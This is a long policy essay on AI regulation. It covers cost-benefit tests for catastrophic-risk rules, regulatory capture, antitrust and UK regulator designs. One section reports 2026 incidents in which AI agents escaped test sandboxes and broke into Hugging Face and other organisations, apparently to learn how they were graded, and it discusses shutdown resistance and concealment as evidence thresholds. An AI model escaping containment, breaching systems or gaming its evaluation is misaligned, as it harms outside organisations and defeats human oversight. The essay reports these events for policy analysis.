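The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in the *Washington University Law Review*, calls rare and very harmful events caused by AI "algorithmic black swans". He thinks lawmakers tend to overlook them, partly because conventional risk analysis encourages lawmakers to dismiss whatever they can't quantify. He complained that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and its American counterparts dealt mainly with immediate risks, which is the opposite of the criticism that the case for new AI laws overlooks present harms. He proposes five principles, one of which is that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

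In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) starts from a rule that engineers already follow, which is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity.

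Price accepts that nobody can derive the probability for AI from statistics, but says the same was true of *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to cite. The comparison is weakened, as Price partly concedes, by the fact that those engineers had designed the component that failed and knew how cold affected it, while nobody has designed a superintelligent system.

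Price and his critics Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly about the burden of proof. Price puts it on people who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it could kill eight billion people. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because a government has to justify limiting anybody's freedom. Price quotes an explanation of why both can make sense. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so serious, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Requiring a developer to report what its agents did is like ordering a test in an emergency room, while imprisoning somebody for training a model needs evidence closer to what a court would demand.

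### The break-even probability

A doctoral researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's blog suggests first asking how likely a harm would have to be to change a decision. People can then argue about whether the actual probability is above or below that level, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

A rule, like the precaution in the liability example, is worth having if it costs less than the average loss it prevents. But a rule usually removes only part of a risk. If it costs *C* and cuts the probability *p* of a loss *L* by a share *r*, it prevents an average loss of *r* × *p* × *L*, so it is worth having if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*).

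If a rule costs $1 billion in total and cuts the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 20%, the break-even probability is $1 billion / (0.2 × $1 trillion), or 0.5%. The table shows the break-even probability for the same disaster when the rule's cost or effectiveness is higher or lower. All the figures are illustrative.

| Cost of the rule | Cuts the risk by 5% | Cuts the risk by 20% | Cuts the risk by 50% |
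|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| $100 billion | Never worth it | 50% | 20% |

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a law if they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance should support the $1 billion rule if it cuts the risk by 20%, but oppose it if it cuts the risk by only 5%. A reporting duty probably belongs near the top of the table and a long pause in AI development near the bottom. Legislators could also follow Kolt and give the worst outcomes extra weight. Counting the $1 trillion loss twice, for example, would halve every figure in the table.

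The cost of the rule and the probability of the disaster must cover the same period. If the rule costs $1 billion every year, the disaster must have a 0.5% chance of happening each year to justify it, which adds up to about 31% over 75 years. Campaigners who compare one year's cost with the risk over a century make their proposal look much better than it is.

The loss from extinction is so large that the formula stops being useful. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do. The loss is then $80,000 trillion, and the $1 billion rule is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above about one in 16 million. Hardly anyone in the debate can claim to know that the chance is lower. But a pause in AI development and a race to build superintelligence before China does would both pass this test, because supporters of each believe that it reduces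 the risk. Price replies to people who invoke tiny risks of enormous losses that experts put the risk from AI far higher than that. This is a fair reply about *p*, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between two opposite policies.

At that point *r* matters more than *p*, and the evidence for it is just as poor. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If so, *r* is negative and a restriction isn't worthwhile even if it has no other drawbacks. A reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident when they thought people could forecast so little. The reader added that policies should work whether the risk is high or negligible. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to campaigners who are sure that a pause would help.

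### If nobody can estimate the probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives legislators a way to discuss the danger without settling on a single probability. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die: one has a star and two are blank. The "belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6 because you have seen a star on one of the six sides. The "plausibility" is 4/6 because the three unseen sides could also have stars.

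The same stated probability can rest on very different evidence. Two experts might both say that AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. One has strong evidence in both directions, a quarter of it for the catastrophe and three-quarters against. The other has hardly any evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The second expert's evidence gives the catastrophe a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

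The $1 billion rule breaks even if the probability of a catastrophe is 0.5%. The first expert has good reason to support it, because their belief in a catastrophe is 25%. For the second expert, 0.5% lies between a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile. Lohn warns, however, that belief and plausibility are not always limits on the true probability.

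That expert could still support cheaper rules, or rules that reveal more about the risk. Suppose a legislator thinks the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is either 0.1% or 2%, and has no reason to favor either figure. If she adopts the $1 billion rule now, she gains $3 billion on average if the higher figure is right and loses $0.8 billion if the lower one is, for an average gain of $1.1 billion. If she could find out first, she would adopt the rule only when the chance was 2%, and her average gain would rise to $1.5 billion. The information would therefore be worth up to $400 million to her, if it arrived before the disaster. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Casper and colleagues' point that when legislators are very uncertain, a modest reporting law can be worth much more than it costs, even if it prevents nothing directly.

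### The same test for a common harm

The test works just as well for the present harms critics want legislators to address. Suppose software wrongly stops 100,000 welfare payments a year and each mistake costs the claimant $2,000, a total loss of $200 million. A rule requiring an official to check each decision would cost $40 million a year. The harm is certain, so *p* is 1, and the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than 20% of the mistakes.

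The benefit of checking is still uncertain, because tired officials may approve whatever the software recommends. But the agency can try the rule in one region for six months and count the mistakes. If checking prevents 10% of them, the agency can drop the rule or improve it. If it prevents half, claimants gain $100 million at a cost of $40 million. By contrast, a legislature that spends $1 billion to prevent a disaster with a 0.5% chance will probably never learn whether the money helped, because a disaster is unlikely with or without the spending.

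Laws against common harms are therefore easier to justify and correct. Counting in dollars also understates their value, because losing $2,000 is far worse for someone who can't pay the rent than for a company. These points don't refute the case for catastrophic-risk laws, since the illustrative $1 billion rule would still be worth its cost at a 2% chance of disaster.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

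The loss-of-control argument was almost entirely theoretical until AI agents began to leave test environments. OpenAI ran its models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the models' actions from affecting the outside world. According to its own account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let models in some sandboxes install software through a service it hosted itself. In most tests the agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but a message board emerged during training in May and June.

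In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how OpenAI was grading them. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into an internal database and some of the company's source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software, according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was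 a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future. Recorded Future describes the attack as the first known case of a model apparently carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish by itself, but says the techniques were mostly familiar.

Companies other than OpenAI have had similar problems. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Google and Meta have also reported agents escaping their test conditions, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?* The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

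Agents can attack real organisations without anybody telling them to, but the known damage from these incidents was small. Even *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, says that they haven't caused significant damage so far. It also says that a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years.

### Bad engineering or loss of control?

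Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, says he has "zero concerns" about the incidents. He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the institute, also blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering.

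They are probably right about this attack. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) agreed in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. But they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, and call for research on better ones.

LeCun's explanation also doesn't weaken the case for regulation. Inspectors check the valves at chemical plants because leaks caused by poor maintenance are preventable. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, didn't take precautions that already existed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves.

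The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. On LeCun's view, agents will escape badly designed sandboxes, and on AI safety researchers' view, capable agents will pursue their tasks beyond the limits people set. Roughly what happened in July would be expected on both views, so the attack gives little reason to prefer either. It would be stronger evidence if an agent escaped a well-built sandbox, successfully hid its actions, or kept working after its developer tried to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the agents were still bad at hiding what they had done and that people noticed them long before they caused serious harm. They think this supports their view that dangerous abilities will develop gradually enough for society to respond.

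### Which feared harms are still speculative?

AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening. Agents have attacked outside organisations on their own, and the British prime minister blames AI for the November attack that disrupted benefit services, though investigators haven't confirmed who was behind it. Nobody has seen an AI-driven attack that does a trillion dollars of damage, but Lohn notes that intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so estimates of a larger attack can start from real data. Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the evidence objection, aren't certain that AI will favour attackers over defenders, yet they say there is enough evidence to justify urgent action. Legislators therefore can't reasonably use that objection to postpone rules on cybersecurity tests, incident reports and liability for agents.

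The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. In the only randomised trial of its kind, novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet, so the trial found no sign that AI helped. But only a handful of people in either group succeeded. A trial would need more than 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%, and this one was much smaller. It also used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than those of late 2026, and it tested novices rather than trained scientists.

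Anthropic has disclosed that military researchers tried to use its AI to create biological weapons, according to GZERO Media. The attempt shows that there is demand for such help, but it doesn't show that the AI provided any. Attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skills that a chatbot can't easily supply. Screening DNA orders is cheap enough to be worthwhile on almost any estimate of the risk. A law that blocked models because of their biological abilities would be much easier to defend if somebody repeated the trial with current models and more participants. A regulator could require developers to pay for this.

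Human extinction from AI remains speculative in the critics' sense. The evidence for it is a chain of reasoning, expert estimates that differ by factors of a hundred or more, and incidents that bear on only part of the chain. GZERO Media reported that Jacob Coxon, when challenged to explain how AI might end humanity, mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Either could kill many people without coming close to killing everyone. GZERO Media doubts that AI will end humanity but argues that such crises should prompt regulation.

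In July 2026, Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that it is valid to worry about existential threats and that he is glad people are researching them. He expects AI's largest effects to take decades. If so, there is time to collect better evidence before deciding on a ban, though there may not be if 80,000 Hours's estimate of one to ten years is right. Legislators can't yet tell which is right, but they could require developers to report every escape and every failed attempt to shut down an agent, since these events are the most likely to show whether a ban is necessary.

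## Do AI companies gain from either side of the argument?

The critics' fourth and last claim is that companies talk about catastrophe because they gain from it. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, divides this accusation into three versions: the warnings advertise the product, draw press coverage away from present harms, or justify rules that leave AI to a few big firms. The third is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control. Alexander calls all three "clearly false". The three lead to different predictions, so one could be true even if the others aren't.

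### Danger as advertising

A customer who hears that an AI system is clever enough to threaten humanity may conclude that it can also do routine work such as accounting. Quartz read one of Dario Amodei's earlier essays partly as a "positioning statement". The accusation that such warnings serve a commercial purpose would gain support if companies warned most when they needed money, or if investors rewarded the warnings themselves.

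The timing is consistent with AI companies gaining from calls for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they called for stricter rules in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. On 30 November, shortly after Anthropic joined the stock market, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI down, and the company's shares rose 5% that day, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

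But the essay also mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Investors may have cared more about Claude's capabilities than its dangers. A better test would compare share prices after many warnings, with and without news about capabilities.

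Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

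Some warnings have been wrong. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, which is a reason to ask for evidence behind the next warning, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's warning was advertising.

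### Tomorrow's models instead of today's products

Critics who say that companies use catastrophe as a distraction would need to show that these companies ask for rules on future models while fighting laws on what they already sell. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, dated 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for compulsory national rules for the handful of companies that build the most capable models. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, better cybersecurity and incident reports.

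Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills. Two deal with AI auditors and assessors, and one with screening orders for synthetic genes. The fourth would require safeguards for children who use companion chatbots, so it addresses a present harm connected with a product OpenAI sells. But his statement doesn't mention biased hiring software or wrongful refusals of benefits.

Anthropic's proposal earlier in the year had a similar gap. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block a model, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could not use that power to block a model for discriminating against older job applicants. But according to Mynavi News, his November essay says companies should remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness,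 even if they have obeyed every AI rule. Keeping liability would help people harmed by today's products, and Timnit Gebru suspects executives want the opposite.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

The economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites this argument in answer to Trump, who had asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

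Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Anthropic. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Anthropic has already accepted this burden, so it gains an advantage once its rivals have to bear it too. Il Foglio cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the two groups that gain when a town bans alcohol sales: preachers who oppose drinking, and smugglers who lose their legal competition. It says Amodei plays both roles.

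A rule that applies equally to every developer can still favour the largest firms. If audits, security and paperwork cost each frontier developer $30 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $60 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $600 million would spend 5%.

California and New York exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of their frontier rules, and Lehane wants a federal law to spare start-ups too. Such exemptions are a good answer to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which predicts that heavy regulation will put new companies out of business as they start. They do less to help a company with $600 million in revenue, which has just lost its exemption and may be the rival that the leading companies fear most. Legislators could make the duties grow with revenue instead of starting all at once.

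Amodei's newest proposal might hurt the market leader or protect it. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. If the rule applies only to record-breaking models, it slows the leader most and lets rivals catch up. If it applies to every company near the frontier, they all slow down together and the leader stays ahead.

The investor David Sacks objects to regulation for a different reason, saying that an agency would be "a DMV for AI", with long queues for approval, and would handicap the whole US industry against China, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, the leading companies are asking for regulation that would hurt them too. Regulation could weaken the industry and still protect its leaders from each other, but critics should say which effect they expect to be larger.

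### What companies did about actual bills

The clearest early test was SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic obtained several of the amendments it asked for, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill applied only to very expensive models, so the leading companies had little reason to fight it if they wanted rules to keep out small rivals. Most of them opposed it, as if they saw regulation only as a burden.

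In September 2024, David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told a Senate committee that chief executives called for regulation while lobbyists tried to kill or weaken "every piece of legislation related to AI", according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024). By March 2025, the leading companies had shifted from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China, as Axios noted in *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). This shift looks more like an adaptation to a new president than part of a long campaign for strict rules.

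OpenAI gave up little by changing its position in September 2026, because California's legislature had already passed all four bills and Newsom signed two of them on the day Lehane announced his support. OpenAI had earlier lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane says the company reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. It may also have expected Congress to legislate after the Hugging Face attack and wanted a law it could accept.

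Money from the industry has gone to both sides. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. OpenAI now lists that act among the state efforts it supports. Brockman's donations were his own, so they don't prove that OpenAI paid to defeat a law it praises, but they show that the company's public position isn't a reliable guide to what its leaders fund.

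In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own legislative proposal. Anthropic's spending is therefore closer to its public statements, but its proposals differ. The draft bill it privately sent to members of Congress would override some state laws. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in many areas. "Many" allows exceptions, and legislators will need to see which version the company's lobbyists support.

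### Permission to slow down together

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Part of his plan was for competing companies to coordinate, which may be illegal. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a joint slowdown under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection.

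Antitrust regulators have good reason to distrust agreements between AI companies to slow development. Even if AI posed no danger, the companies would gain, because each could spend less on training without losing customers to a faster rival. Customers would wait longer for better models. But an agreement could also let a company be more careful without falling behind its competitors, and the risk of falling behind is a central problem in the case for new AI laws. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter companies even from cooperation that is demonstrably beneficial.

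Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He thought the companies wanted barriers against challengers. A month earlier, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If so, customers have a lot to lose from a joint slowdown.

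How narrow the waiver would be is in dispute. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond comparing safety tests. In October Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption". (A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that keeps competitors out.)

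Lehane said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust waiver to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for such talks, and noted that US authorities already allow competitors to share information on cybersecurity. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver.

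Congress could avoid most of this dispute by setting a legal limit on the pace of AI development, because companies would then not have to agree on one privately. If it instead granted a waiver for such agreements, it could require a government official to attend every meeting, forbid discussion of prices and release dates, and make the waiver expire after a year.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Alexander first replies to the cynics that experts with no stake in AI companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, and the warnings of Yoshua Bengio and of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

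Alexander also shows that some of the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei took part in a debate about the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. He told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to the question of how to raise more money.

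This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude. But Alexander goes too far when he calls the capture story clearly false, because a sincere person can still prefer the rule that suits his company. Hedley's account suggests that people at the same company can have quite different motives, so Amodei's sincerity is weak evidence of why OpenAI's lobbyists support a bill.

### When present harms are the useful subject

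Amodei's position suits Anthropic, but companies can also gain from calling for attention to current problems. When Nick Clegg of Meta did so in 2023, the company was releasing the weights of its models, and many of the proposed rules on future risks would have restricted such releases.

His motives don't make the critics wrong, since they had reached the same view without sharing Meta's interests. We could tell whether a company cares about present harms or merely finds them convenient by whether it supports laws against them. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, went to court against Colorado's law on discrimination.

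### How much should a speaker's interest matter?

Whether a speaker stands to gain matters most when people have to take their word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a type of model is dangerous. An executive who profits from warnings would issue one 90% of the time if the model was dangerous and 60% of the time if it wasn't. His warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. A warning from an academic who would issue one 60% of the time if the model was dangerous and 10% of the time if it wasn't should raise it to 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why a warning from someone who stands to gain is weak evidence but not worthless.

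Amodei's September essay contains both weak and strong testimony. He predicted that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this prediction, so readers can only decide whether to trust him. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also admitted that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious. This admission is easier to believe because it could drive away Anthropic's customers.

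People can assess a law without relying on its supporters' testimony. Anyone can check whether liability fails when a harm costs more than the company is worth, or whether a threshold spares small firms, without asking who benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and shouldn't set its pace. That objection supports having a public regulator. Amodei also warned in November that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

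### Making capture harder

The regulator would still have to resist the companies it supervises, and its ability to do so would depend heavily on who pays the people who check the models. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Neither arrangement proves that an evaluator is biased, but an evaluator that could lose $1 billion has an obvious reason to be lenient. This is another reason for the regulator to assign evaluators itself and bill the developers.

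Evaluators also need access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes their findings. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators direct contact with staff and the right to publish without its editorial control. Infobae reports that the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A law could make this promise a legal right and let the regulator, instead of the company, decide what is sensitive. It could also require officials to publish records of their meetings with developers and, before changing a rule, to consult smaller competitors and groups representing job applicants and benefit claimants.

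Politicians can capture a regulator too. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. This is sensible, since a president may have friends and enemies among the developers. Fixed terms that end in different years would make it harder for one government to replace all the commissioners at once. Commissioners who own shares in a developer, or have close relatives working there, should take no part in decisions about that company or its direct rivals.

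## Can one law or one regulator deal with both kinds of harm?

A single AI regulator would have to divide its time between frontier models and ordinary hiring software, even if its commissioners had no stake in any AI company. Legislators could instead create a separate body for each, or give one body both jobs and try to make sure it does both. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, recommended one AI bill and one regulator to cover harms from biased decisions to loss of control.

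### The human rights committee's plan

The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, according to Mondaq. AI systems can repeat the bias in the data they learn from. Developers train language models on text from websites, and someone who combines several anonymous datasets can sometimes identify the people in them. People can't easily challenge a decision if they aren't told that software helped to make it.

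The committee also considered loss of control. Mondaq reports that the committee cited OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The concern does not seem to have been limited to the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, who also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. Alton (2025), who chaired the inquiry before him, wrote that at one of its sessions he had quoted Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats.

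The committee's main complaint is that existing law applies mostly to whoever uses an AI system and much less to whoever built it. The Equality Act covers employers and businesses that serve the public, but it may not reach a developer that sells only to other businesses. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, and private companies do nearly all AI development. Developers can also write contracts that exclude their liability.

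Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, sells access to Alder 5 to a recruitment firm, which uses it to build screening software for employers. The software marks down applicants with career gaps, so it rejects many women who took time off to raise children. A rejected applicant can sue the employer. But the employer can't fix the software, and its contract may stop it from claiming against the recruitment firm. If the bias comes from Alder 5 itself, Alder is best placed to remove it but has the least legal reason to.

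The committee would require every company in this chain to look for unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on the company's role and how serious the risk is. Alder would probably have to test its model for bias and tell the recruitment firm about known weaknesses. The firm would have to test its software on realistic applications, and the employer would have to tell applicants about the software and monitor the results. The bill would set out principles and leave such details to codes of practice. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), these duties are among 20 recommendations.

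In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes few duties for low-risk systems, but systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee would ban some uses altogether, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. It also says the mere presence of a human shouldn't count as meaningful human involvement in an automated decision, which would stop agencies from avoiding the safeguards by having an official click a button.

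The committee wants an independent oversight body with powers to:

- test AI systems, and approve or refuse high-risk ones;
- order companies to withdraw a system from the market;
- publish compulsory codes of practice and penalise companies that break them;
- keep a public record of incidents;
- order remedies in individual cases, without prohibitive costs for the person affected.

The power to order remedies would matter most to an applicant rejected by software, who might otherwise need a lawyer and an expert witness to find out why. It would also make the regulator partly a court, which few plans for frontier AI regulators propose.

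The single oversight body would share the work of testing AI systems with AISI, which the committee also wants to put on a statutory footing. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, and if it found a model dangerous, the oversight body would presumably be the one to forbid its release.

The committee also wants a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the UK has signed. Ratification might achieve less than one would expect, since the data protection regulator said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that it wouldn't materially change the regulator's powers.

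The plan shows that a legislator can want a new AI law and regulator mainly because of harms people already suffer, but not that one body would deal well with both kinds of harm.

### Who would act on which harm?

Suppose evaluators find that Alder 5 gives serious help with biological weapons, as well as marking down women. The table shows who would act on each problem under four designs.

| Design | Discriminatory decision | Dangerous model | What could fall between |
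|---|---|---|---|
| One body for all AI, as the human rights committee wants | The new body, which could order a remedy | AISI would test it and the new body could forbid it | Cases that the new body and the older regulators each leave to the other |
| A frontier regulator beside the sectoral ones, as the Commons business committee wants | Equality and data protection regulators, or a court | The frontier regulator | Bias that comes from a frontier model, and danger from a model it doesn't cover |
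| The EU's AI Act | National authorities | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Products that one company builds on another's model |
| Stronger sectoral regulators and a narrow frontier bill, as the Tony Blair Institute proposed | Existing regulators, with more money and powers | AISI would advise, and ministers might get interim powers | Fields with no regulator, and a dangerous model that nobody can stop |

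A separate frontier regulator would have a clear job, but it might only be able to act on catastrophic risks. The equality regulator might have no power over Alder, so bias in Alder 5 could fall outside both regulators' powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also recommends digital rights and better routes to redress, so its plan would leave a smaller gap than a frontier regulator alone.

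The EU divides supervision between the AI Office, which covers general-purpose models, and national authorities, which cover most high-risk products, such as hiring software. If a national authority suspected that Alder 5 was the source of the bias, it would need the AI Office's help to find out. Protection also depends on each country setting up its authorities properly. Ireland's parliament was still considering its own AI bill in July 2026, according to the Oireachtas (2026). The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk products.

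The Tony Blair Institute thought in 2024 that existing regulators knew their fields best but often lacked money, expertise and powers. It said a bill limited to frontier AI could be justified only if there was a plan to fix these gaps, and that calling such a bill an "AI bill" might mislead people into expecting more. It also wanted AISI to share what it learned with other regulators. If AISI noticed that Alder 5 rated women lower, for example, it could tell the equality regulator, which might otherwise wait years for a complaint.

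The weakness of the institute's design is that a government can carry out the frontier half and neglect the rest. The institute also left open whether a frontier regulator should be set up soon or in a later bill, so at first AISI might find a serious danger that no one has the power to act on. A witness quoted by the UK Parliament expected the government's promised bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

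### How have existing regulators coped?

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly. The three that appeared before the human rights committee in February 2026 were less convinced than the committee that the law was inadequate. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said the office had the powers it needed. The office was also about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, couldn't immediately think of an AI problem that none of the three covered, though he said some chatbots and image generators didn't fit squarely within the online safety rules.

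Regulators have some reason to protect their own powers, but there is evidence for their view. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the UK, the consumer regulator reminded companies that existing law applied in full to the agent, and said that Meta had made its terms fairer. Three other regulators also issued statements, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. So Britain's regulators can respond to a new AI product without an AI law. But fairer terms don't show whether an agent might break into another company's computers.

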